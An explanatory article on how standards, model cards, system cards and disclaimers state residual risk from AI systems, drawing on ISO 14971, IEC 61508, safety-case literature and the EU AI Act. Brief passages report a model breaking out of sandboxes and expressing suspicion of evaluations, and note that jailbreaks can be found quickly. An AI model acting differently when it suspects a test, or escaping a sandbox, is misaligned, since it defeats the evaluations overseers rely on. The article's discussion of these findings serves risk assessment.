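# How AI safety standards, model cards and developer disclaimers describe residual risk

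## What a statement of residual risk says

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. No safeguard for an AI system works every time, so a developer that releases a system has to decide how much remaining risk to accept and what to tell people about it. Developers describe this risk in several kinds of document, and their statements can look contradictory. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the long safety document released with the model, Anthropic assessed "overall alignment risk as very low". Yet under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree that they "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions" without checking them independently.

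Both statements can be true because they concern different harms. Alignment risk is the danger that a model does serious damage by acting on aims its developers did not intend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this risk is rated "low" for the newest Claude models. The terms deal with ordinary mistakes, and a model that almost never sabotages anything can still get a tax rule wrong every day. Readers are misled when they take "low" or "very low" as reassurance about a harm the developer was not rating.

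### Hazard, harm and acceptable risk

The vocabulary comes from product safety, usually from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both federations of national standards bodies, wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

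If a chatbot sometimes invents drug doses, the invented dose is the hazard and a poisoned patient is the harm. The risk depends on how many people ask about doses, how often the chatbot gets one wrong, how dangerous the wrong dose is, and whether a pharmacist catches the error first.

ISO/IEC define a "risk reduction measure", which AI developers call a safeguard, as any action that removes a hazard or reduces a risk. They rank design changes first, because a safe design tends to stay safe. Guards and protective devices come second, because they can fail or people can bypass them. Information for users comes last, because users may not follow it, and ISO/IEC forbid designers to use it as a substitute for the other two. A sentence telling users to check the output is therefore the weakest kind of safeguard.

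Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Acceptable risk, which ISO/IEC prefer to call "tolerable", is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. ISO/IEC also tell committees to weigh the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, and to consider cost-effectiveness. This guidance doesn't set a numerical threshold or specify who decides what society accepts. For the most capable AI models, the developer has largely made that decision.

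ISO/IEC discourage the word "safe" where a plainer one will do ("protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet"), because the public tends to take it to mean free from every hazard. They define it as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so the definition doesn't cover a hazard that nobody has recognised.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the general management standard ISO 31000 uses a second definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. Under that definition, a company can deal with a risk by transferring it to someone else. The paper leaves transfer out of its own account because transferring a risk does not reduce harm. A disclaimer that moves a loss from developer to user therefore lowers the developer's risk in the ISO 31000 sense but leaves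 the residual risk in the Guide 51 sense unchanged.

### Standards, cards and disclaimers

Committees of experts sent by national bodies write safety standards, and the national bodies vote on the result. A Guide needs approval from at least 75 percent of the bodies that vote. Manufacturers, test laboratories and regulators are the main readers. A standard has no legal force by itself, though a manufacturer can use compliance with some product standards to show a regulator that it has met the law. A standard sets out a method for estimating risk or lists requirements that the committee expects to keep the risk tolerable. It does not normally include an estimate for one company's product. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems, which do one task, and predate today's general-purpose models.

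Developers write their own model cards and system cards, which customers, researchers and policymakers read. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, test results and limitations, while a system card can run to hundreds of pages and usually ends with a judgment about risk. A card is not a contract, although some laws now attach consequences to what developers publish about safety.

Disclaimers are written for the individual user and have contractual force. Anthropic's terms are a contract that a person accepts by using the service. Anthropic supplies Claude "as is", caps what a user can recover, and acknowledges that some jurisdictions do not allow such limits. So the document that binds the user most tightly also contains the least information about risk. It names a hazard, inaccurate output, but not how often it occurs or what damage it does. ISO/IEC ask that a warning state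 the hazard, the harm, and the consequences of ignoring it.

### The original model card

Model cards were originally much more modest than today's system cards. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. Models then came with almost no documentation, unlike electronic components, which had datasheets, and serious errors kept coming to light only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

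The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and "Caveats and Recommendations". The main section is the quantitative analyses, which break results down by group so that a good average cannot hide a bad result for some people. Residual risk comes up mainly in the last two sections. Under ethical considerations, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm was and how large. Developers who could not determine this were to note that they had considered the harms and that these "remain unknown". The caveats section was for remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or further testing needed in light of the results.

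"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. One covers a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. It lists as caveats that the data did not capture race or skin type, that gender was recorded as male or not male, and that an ideal test set would add details of skin type, camera and lighting. The other covers a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, and its caveat is that the artificial test sentences covered only a small set of very specific comments. These lists of exclusions are honest and useful, but neither card includes an estimate of how likely or how severe any harm would be, which is the hardest part of the format to fill in.

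Mitchell and colleagues also kept the decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable separate from the card. They intended a card to accompany a model after "careful review" had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, but none of the card's nine sections covers that review or the rule behind it. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing in addition to cards.

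Model cards were nevertheless in wide use by 2025, when *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also publishing system cards, reasoning that risk arises from the whole product, including its filters and interfaces, and not only from the model. The survey found no common content or format, which makes it hard for buyers to compare products.

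### What a complete statement contains

Together, the definitions in Guide 51, the prompts in the original model card and ordinary risk management suggest that a reader needs to know seven things for a claim about residual risk to mean much.

- The harm: who or what suffers, and how badly.
- The unit: per use, per year, or per fleet, meaning all copies of the system together.
- The level: a number, a range, or a word that the developer has tied to one.
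- The evidence: tests, incident records or expert judgement.
- The acceptance criterion: the rule that says how much risk is acceptable, preferably one that the developer fixed before testing.
- The confidence: how far the true figure could lie from the stated one.
- The exclusions: users, uses and hazards that the developer left out on purpose.

The unit of a risk figure is easy to overlook, but the same system has very different figures per use, per person and across all users. Suppose the chance of a harmful error is one in a million per use. Someone who uses the system 50 times a year faces a yearly chance of about one in 20,000. If 20 million people each use it that often, the developer should expect about 1,000 harmful errors a year across a billion uses.

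Ratings in words rather than numbers also make the level of risk hard to judge. Anthropic gave its reason for moving its alignment rating from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1, but a reader cannot tell from the two words alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. On evidence, ISO/IEC warn that a clean incident record does not necessarily imply a low risk. A criterion that nobody can see is hard to distinguish from a judgement made afterwards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed the next threshold for biological risk, then asked what higher number would have crossed it.

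A complete statement can be short, as this invented example shows. A hospital's dosing assistant answers 100,000 questions a year. Its developer states that it expects fewer than eight dangerous wrong doses a year across the whole service, with 95 percent confidence, because 40,000 test questions of the same kind produced none. The developer had set a limit of ten before testing, and the estimate excludes questions in languages other than English. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Here that bound is 3 in 40,000, or 7.5 in 100,000.

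### When the analysis itself is wrong

The 95 percent in that example accounts only for bad luck in the draw of test questions. The real questions may be harder than the test ones, the staff who graded the answers may have used an out-of-date dosing table, or there may be a hazard nobody thought of. These are unmodelled risks, and a developer cannot simply list them as it can the exclusions.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to reason about it. They were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Their starting point is that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated its probability *given that the argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

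P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the chance that the analysis is sound times the risk if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of some harm at 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the chance of harm is 1 in 100. The case where the analysis is sound contributes 0.999 × 0.000001, or just under 1 in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the analyst's figure, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

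This changes which further work reduces risk most. If the developer adds safeguards and the analyst's figure drops tenfold, to 1 in 10,000,000, the total falls only from about 11 in a million to about 10. Halving the chance of a flaw instead lowers the total to 6. Below a certain level, readers learn almost nothing from a smaller headline number.

The effect is large only when the stated probability is very small. For a risk that an expert puts at 10 percent, the correction might be a thousandth of a percentage point. For the collider, the correction is much larger than the stated probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which takes up the argument for use in court, mentions a physicist who put the odds of a black-hole disaster below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that figure.

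To estimate how often analyses are flawed, Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical estimate put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones. They regard this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. An AI developer's case for low risk has the same parts. The theory might be that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, the model is the list of ways harm could occur, and the calculations are the scoring of the tests. If each part has a 99 percent chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 97 percent chance. The remaining 3 percent would make the total risk in the example above about 300 times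 the stated figure.

An error in the analysis can understate a tiny risk by far more than it can overstate it, because there is almost no room below the stated figure and a great deal above. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that the true risk could as easily be lower. A more serious objection is that the inputs are guesses. The formula shows which numbers a developer has to justify, but it cannot supply them. In the worked example, if the chance of harm under a flawed analysis is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total is only a tenth above the stated figure.

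A second analysis can reduce the risk from a flawed first analysis if the two are independent. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both will be flawed only once in a million, and the total risk falls back almost to the stated figure. Independence is hard to achieve for AI. Help Net Security reports that outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It also reports that the model's outputs expressed suspicion of an evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, every analysis that relies on such tests shares the same flaw, and adding more testers does not remove it.

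## Standards for medical devices and industrial controls

Medical devices and industrial controls already have standards for deciding how much risk may remain. Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, which takes them through a sequence of judgements using limits they set themselves. Designers of industrial control systems follow IEC 61508, which ranks safeguards by how often they fail. Both standards start from a list of hazards, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose AI model.

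### Medical devices, step by step

The current edition of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025, applies to all medical devices, including software that is itself a device, such as a program that reads X-rays. The manufacturer first writes a plan with objective criteria for acceptable risk. ISO does not specify an acceptable level, and it notes that people can place different values on the same risk.

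Take a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a vein at a rate the nurse types in.

1. The manufacturer records the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, lists the hazards, and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. A nurse might type 50 instead of 5.0 and deliver ten times the dose.
2. It compares each estimate with the criteria in the plan.
3. Where a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and checks that they work.
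4. It compares each residual risk with the criteria again, and looks for new risks that the safeguards have created. A pump that refuses high rates could block a large dose that a patient needs in an emergency.
5. If a residual risk still fails the criteria and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the medical benefit outweighs it.
6. It judges all the residual risks together against the benefits of the device.
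7. It tells users about the significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device.

After release, the manufacturer collects information from production and use and acts on anything relevant to safety. This is the main protection against hazards it missed in the first step.

*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, an article from Britain's national standards body, BSI, explains that step 6 is needed because several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one. For example, if one safeguard controls two separate risks, a single failure exposes the patient to both. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer has to add safeguards, change the device or narrow its intended use, perhaps by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of that works, it has to abandon the device.

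The disclosure in step 7 does not make the device safer, but a doctor who knows about the side effects can choose a different device for a particular patient. BSI's examples of these side effects are reddened skin after radiation therapy and blood in the urine after shock-wave treatment of kidney stones.

### Whether a warning reduces risk

Step 3 follows the order of measures in Guide 51, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems. For the pump, a safe design might be a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. A protective measure might be an alarm that sounds when the rate is unusual. Information for safety might be a label telling nurses to check the decimal point.

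Europe had a formal dispute over whether a manufacturer may count the label when it calculates residual risk. A manufacturer that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the law's matching requirements. The European Commission therefore cares whether the standard agrees with the law, and in November 2010 it objected that several medical standards, including ISO 14971, did not. European standards bodies responded with a new edition, which BSI published in Britain as *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012). They left the requirements unchanged and added annexes listing seven "content deviations" between the standard and the EU directives on medical devices.

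The seventh deviation concerned warnings. The ISO standard counted information for safety as a way of controlling risk, but the directive required manufacturers to inform users of the *residual* risks, the ones left after control. Under the annex, manufacturers therefore "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users". The fifth deviation required manufacturers to use all three kinds of control measure unless the extra ones would not improve safety, whereas the ISO standard let them stop once one kind had made the risk acceptable.

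Notified bodies, the private organisations that check devices for the EU market, responded together with industry associations in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that the annex had treated two kinds of information as one. Disclosure of residual risk describes what may go wrong, and the group agreed that manufacturers may not claim it reduces risk. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid. The group argued that manufacturers may count this information as reducing risk, because users who follow it can prevent harm. It told auditors to ask for proof that the information was effective. The Commission never accepted the paper.

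The two sides also disagreed about cost. Many engineers reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets them stop when further safety would cost far too much for what it achieves. The annex ruled out economic considerations. The group replied that the directive's preamble mentioned them, and that a strict reading of "as far as possible" gives a manufacturer no point at which to stop reducing risk.

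The law has since changed. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), puts information for safety third in the order of risk control measures and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks, which is the distinction the notified bodies had drawn. It also defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This definition limits how far manufacturers must reduce risk, but it does not mention cost. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, the 2021 annexes show a closer match between the standard and the law than the 2012 edition, which listed many deviations.

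The notified bodies interpreted the wording more accurately, but the Commission's worry about incentives remains. A warning costs almost nothing to print, so a manufacturer that may count it as reducing risk has a reason to write one instead of redesigning the product, even though a court may still find the design defective. The error in the stated risk depends on how many users comply. If a manufacturer assumes that nine in ten users will follow a warning and only one in ten does, it will claim to have cut the risk by 90 percent when it has cut it by 10 percent, and the true residual risk will be nine times the stated one.

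The same distinction applies to AI disclaimers. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is disclosure, and neither side would let a developer lower its risk estimate because of it. An instruction to confirm a drug dose with a pharmacist is information for safety. On the notified bodies' view, a developer could lower its risk estimate because of that instruction if there were evidence that users follow it.

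### Protection as a number

IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that respond to dangerous conditions, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. Engineers call each such job a safety function. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, relays performed these functions until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, and engineers feared that a software fault could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it. IEC published the first edition in 1998, after years of work by industry on how to use such controllers safely.

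A designer works backwards from the accident rate the company will tolerate. Suppose the pressure climbs too high once a year, and the company will accept a burst tank once in 2,000 years. The shut-off can then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. IEC sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below, and 0.0005 falls in SIL 3. For functions that work continuously, or that the plant needs more than once a year, IEC sets the levels by dangerous failures per hour instead.

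| Level | Chance of failure per demand (needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuous) | Dangerous failures a year across 1,000 units running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0.009 to 0.09 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.09 to 0.9 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.9 to 9 |
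| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 9 to 90 |

The last column is simple multiplication. For example, a dangerous failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 and counts as SIL 2. At that rate, one unit running all year (8,760 hours) has about a 1 in 1,140 chance of a dangerous failure. Across 1,000 units, the expected number is 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.0000001 = 0.876, or about 0.9 a year, and at least one unit will fail dangerously in roughly 58 percent of years. A dangerous failure means that the protection is missing if someone needs it, not that an accident has happened.

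Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allows a designer to assume that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the right action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with regular monitoring, the figure may be as low as one in a hundred. If an operator independently catches nine out of ten pressure rises at the tank, the automatic shut-off may fail once in 200 demands instead of once in 2,000, and the requirement drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The Commission refused this kind of credit to medical warnings, but the operator has an alarm, a written procedure and training, which someone reading a notice under a chat window does not have.

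Testing alone can rarely confirm such low rates. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a unit fails less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure. That is about 3,400 years for one unit, or 3.4 years for 1,000. Engineers instead calculate the rate from failure records for sensors, valves and other parts that break at random. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software failures are systematic rather than random, meaning that the same fault produces the same failure whenever the right conditions occur.

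IEC therefore also sets requirements for hardware design, software development and working procedures at each SIL, and these grow stricter with the level. Lundteigen warns that the failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions. A SIL certificate for software is mostly evidence about how carefully its developers worked. HSE accepts no claim below 10<sup>-9</sup> dangerous failures per hour, however good the calculation looks. This floor is a crude allowance for errors in the analysis, the problem that Ord and colleagues described.

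### Hazards that nobody has listed

IEC 61508 mainly concerns equipment that fails. A driver-assistance system can cause a crash even when every part works, for example if its camera mistakes the side of a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They shrink the unknown hazardous group by searching for such scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. Each one they find moves to the known hazardous group, where they can address it.

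Some hazardous scenarios always remain unknown, so the manufacturer sets a target, such as a number of driving hours without a new hazardous event, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument holds only if the test driving resembles later driving, which is hard to show for rare events. It also needs a criterion that engineers can test. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), existing automotive standards assume that someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for its parts. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under set conditions and hand control back to the driver on request.

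UL 4600 (2020), a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no required failure rate, but it gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the developer to consider and requires an independent assessment. The developer must also track indicators in service that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if the case assumes that the vehicle almost never loses sight of a pedestrian, the developer has to count how often it does, and losing sight more often than assumed counts against the case even when nobody gets hurt.

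### Why the numbers do not transfer easily

A failure rate depends on both the system and how it is used. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares safety software under IEC 61508 with a language-model service on ten points. In the simplest IEC case, the assessor draws test demands from the plant's real pattern of use, resets the system between demands, and judges each result against a written specification. The share of demands that end in a dangerous failure is then an estimate of the probability that the next demand will.

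Each part of that procedure is harder with a general-purpose model. To begin with, nobody knows the pattern of use, and it differs between users, so no single failure rate describes the model. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see errors about 13 percent of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would see them about 41 percent of the time.

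The wording of a request also matters. Zhao reports that the accuracy of one older open model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed only the format of the prompt. Newer models may vary less, but a developer that tests one phrasing of each question still learns little about how the model handles other phrasings.

Test results may also depend on one another. Suppose 2,000 responses come from 100 long conversations, and an early mistake in a conversation makes the later responses wrong too. The developer then has closer to 100 independent tests. If none fails, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.15 percent. Grading adds error too, because human graders disagree and AI graders tend to favour longer answers and their own answers. Developers also change models, instructions and filters often, and each change can make the old evidence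 out of date.

The number of faults found in testing does not give a failure rate either. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten. This reasoning assumes that nobody is looking for the rare faults. Someone looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may find such a fault in an afternoon and post it online.

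Reliability targets in the two fields are also very far apart. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, compares the SIL 4 rates used for critical railway functions with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. SIL 4 rates are per hour and accuracy is a share of answers, but a model that makes one decision a second with 99 percent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a million were dangerous, the rate would be thousands of times too high for SIL 4.

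Engineers can keep numerical claims in two ways, one of which is to narrow the claim. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes. The developer would need to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure. About 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The threshold is hypothetical, and at 1,000 conversations a day it would still allow up to 25 serious failures.

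The other way is to put conventional protection around the AI, so that the number describes the protection and not the AI. Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024*, a national adoption of an international technical report, covers both this arrangement and the use of AI inside the safety function itself. Conventional protection suits a robot arm, because a simple sensor can cut the power whatever the AI does. General-purpose models often have no equivalent safe state, because refusing to answer is safe when someone asks for a weapon design but can be dangerous when someone asks how to treat a choking child.

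### Safety cases and the risk owner

A safety case does not need a failure rate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases can also be used for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other hazardous industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method.

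Their main complaint is that most proposed safety cases for frontier AI come after training and amount to an argument that the developer tested the model and found nothing too dangerous. In aerospace, a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A proper case would begin before training, cover choices such as what data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

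In that process, the developer first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces what it cannot eliminate and documents what it has done about the remainder. A "risk owner" or duty holder then decides whether to accept the residual risk or reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model's knowledge comes from training data too large to clean completely. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse such requests, finds that this works imperfectly, and adds a second kind of training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that side effect. Looking for risks that the safeguards create, such as this one, is step 4 of ISO 14971.

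Developers already accept residual risk whenever they release a model, and the York group regards this acceptance as implicit in system cards and safety policies. A written record would show which risk was accepted, on what evidence, and who is responsible for the decision. The paper leaves open whether the company or an individual should own the risk. A named individual would be easier to hold to account, because "the company" can mean a committee whose members each relied on the others.

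Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases distort thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a traditional safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which answers the objection only if developers start early. Their own field has also produced safety cases that were started late. They call this "paper safety" and trace the idea to Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan.

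Feakins and colleagues concede that if the harm is human extinction, even a negligible probability seems to give an infinite risk. They therefore turn to ALARP, under which the owner may release the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This makes a decision possible, but the decision depends on the owner's judgement of what is disproportionate. The owner of a frontier model also earns the revenue from releasing it, while most of the people exposed to a catastrophe have no part in the decision. In Britain's nuclear industry a regulator can reject the owner's judgement, so the comparison would hold only if a risk owner at an AI company faced an equally independent check.

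## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act makes the company that supplies an AI system decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, and lets public authorities check the decision. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must follow specific articles on risk management and documentation. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have broader duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. The law sets no maximum level of risk for either group.

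### High-risk systems

Under the main rule for high-risk systems, in the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges, but the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The process in Article 9 resembles the one in ISO 14971. Both cover foreseeable misuse and monitoring after release, and both put safeguards in much the same order. Article 9 also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. It has no explicit equivalent of the step in which a device manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs a risk that fails the acceptability criteria.

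Earlier wording of the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", the phrase behind the dispute over medical devices. Under the final text, they must reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable, which gives them somewhat more room to stop reducing it.

Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could set a limit of wrongly rejecting 5 percent of qualified applicants. If the tool screens 40,000 qualified applicants in a year, that limit allows 2,000 wrongful rejections. A competitor could choose 8 percent, which allows 3,200, and both would have set a threshold before testing. The Act requires the threshold to suit the system's intended purpose, but it gives no figure for hiring or any other use.

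Article 9 also has no rule about statistical error. If the provider tests the tool on 400 qualified applicants and it wrongly rejects 16, the measured rate is 4 percent and the tool passes. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 2 to 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The provider would need about 2,000 test cases, with the same measured rate, to rule out a true rate above 5 percent.

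Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, this leaves out some of the most important residual risk, because a risk that the provider cannot reduce remains in full. The provider of the hiring tool might argue, for example, that it has no control over how many recruiters an employer keeps to check the rankings. A regulator could answer that the "overall residual risk" includes everything that remains, and the wording does not settle which reading is correct.

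### What the provider has to tell its customers

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists what the instructions for use must contain, and a notice that the system can make mistakes would not be enough to comply. The provider has to state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstance that could change it. It also has to describe the uses and conditions that could lead to risks, including foreseeable misuse, and the human oversight that the system needs. Where appropriate, it must report performance for particular groups of people, as Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to do.

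The instructions do not have to include an estimate of the residual risk, the criterion for accepting it, or the provider's reasons for doing so. Article 11, included in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the provider to demonstrate compliance in separate technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies.

The instructions go only to deployers, the Act's term for organisations and professionals that use a system, such as an employer that buys the hiring tool. Job applicants do not receive them, although another article requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using such a system.

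Article 14 relies on human oversight for risks that persist after the other safeguards. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The residual risk of the hiring tool therefore depends partly on recruiters whom the provider does not employ.

### The draft European standard

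Under Article 40 of the Act, an AI system that complies with a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and listed, gets a presumption of conformity, as medical devices can. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it.

The standard that would do this for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO 14971 takes the same approach and has a similar structure. The draft also has clauses on how providers establish and update their criteria, and an annex on the objective evidence behind them.

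The draft standard takes its definition of acceptable risk from Guide 51, which refers to the current values of society, and a company is not well placed to determine these. The sample text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, partly addresses this problem. According to a note, consultation is useful when a provider defines its criteria, and the draft recognises charities, advocacy groups and independent experts as representatives of the people a system is likely to affect.

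Fundamental rights fit this method less well than injuries do. The draft counts any interference with a right as harm, even if the person suffers no detriment and never learns of it, as with covert surveillance. It also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. Product safety assumes some small probability of harm always remains. A provider that sets an acceptable rate for violating an absolute right seems to permit something the law forbids, yet a limit of zero would exclude any system that could fail. An annex covers criteria for interference with rights.

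According to the catalogue entry, the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026 and the publication date is 30 March 2027. In Germany the comment period ran until 11 November 2026, as listed in *AI Risk Management* (2026) by DIN, the national standards body. Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité shows that a companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, has already been published.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes this route, companies could be using it before the committee has answered objections to how it handles acceptance criteria. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity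 only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it. If standards remain unavailable, the European Commission's *Article 41* allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt its own common specifications.

Late standards helped bring about the July 2026 amendment to the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, attributes part of an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. If the standard appears on schedule, providers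 of stand-alone systems will have about eight months to apply it, minus the time the Commission takes to review it.

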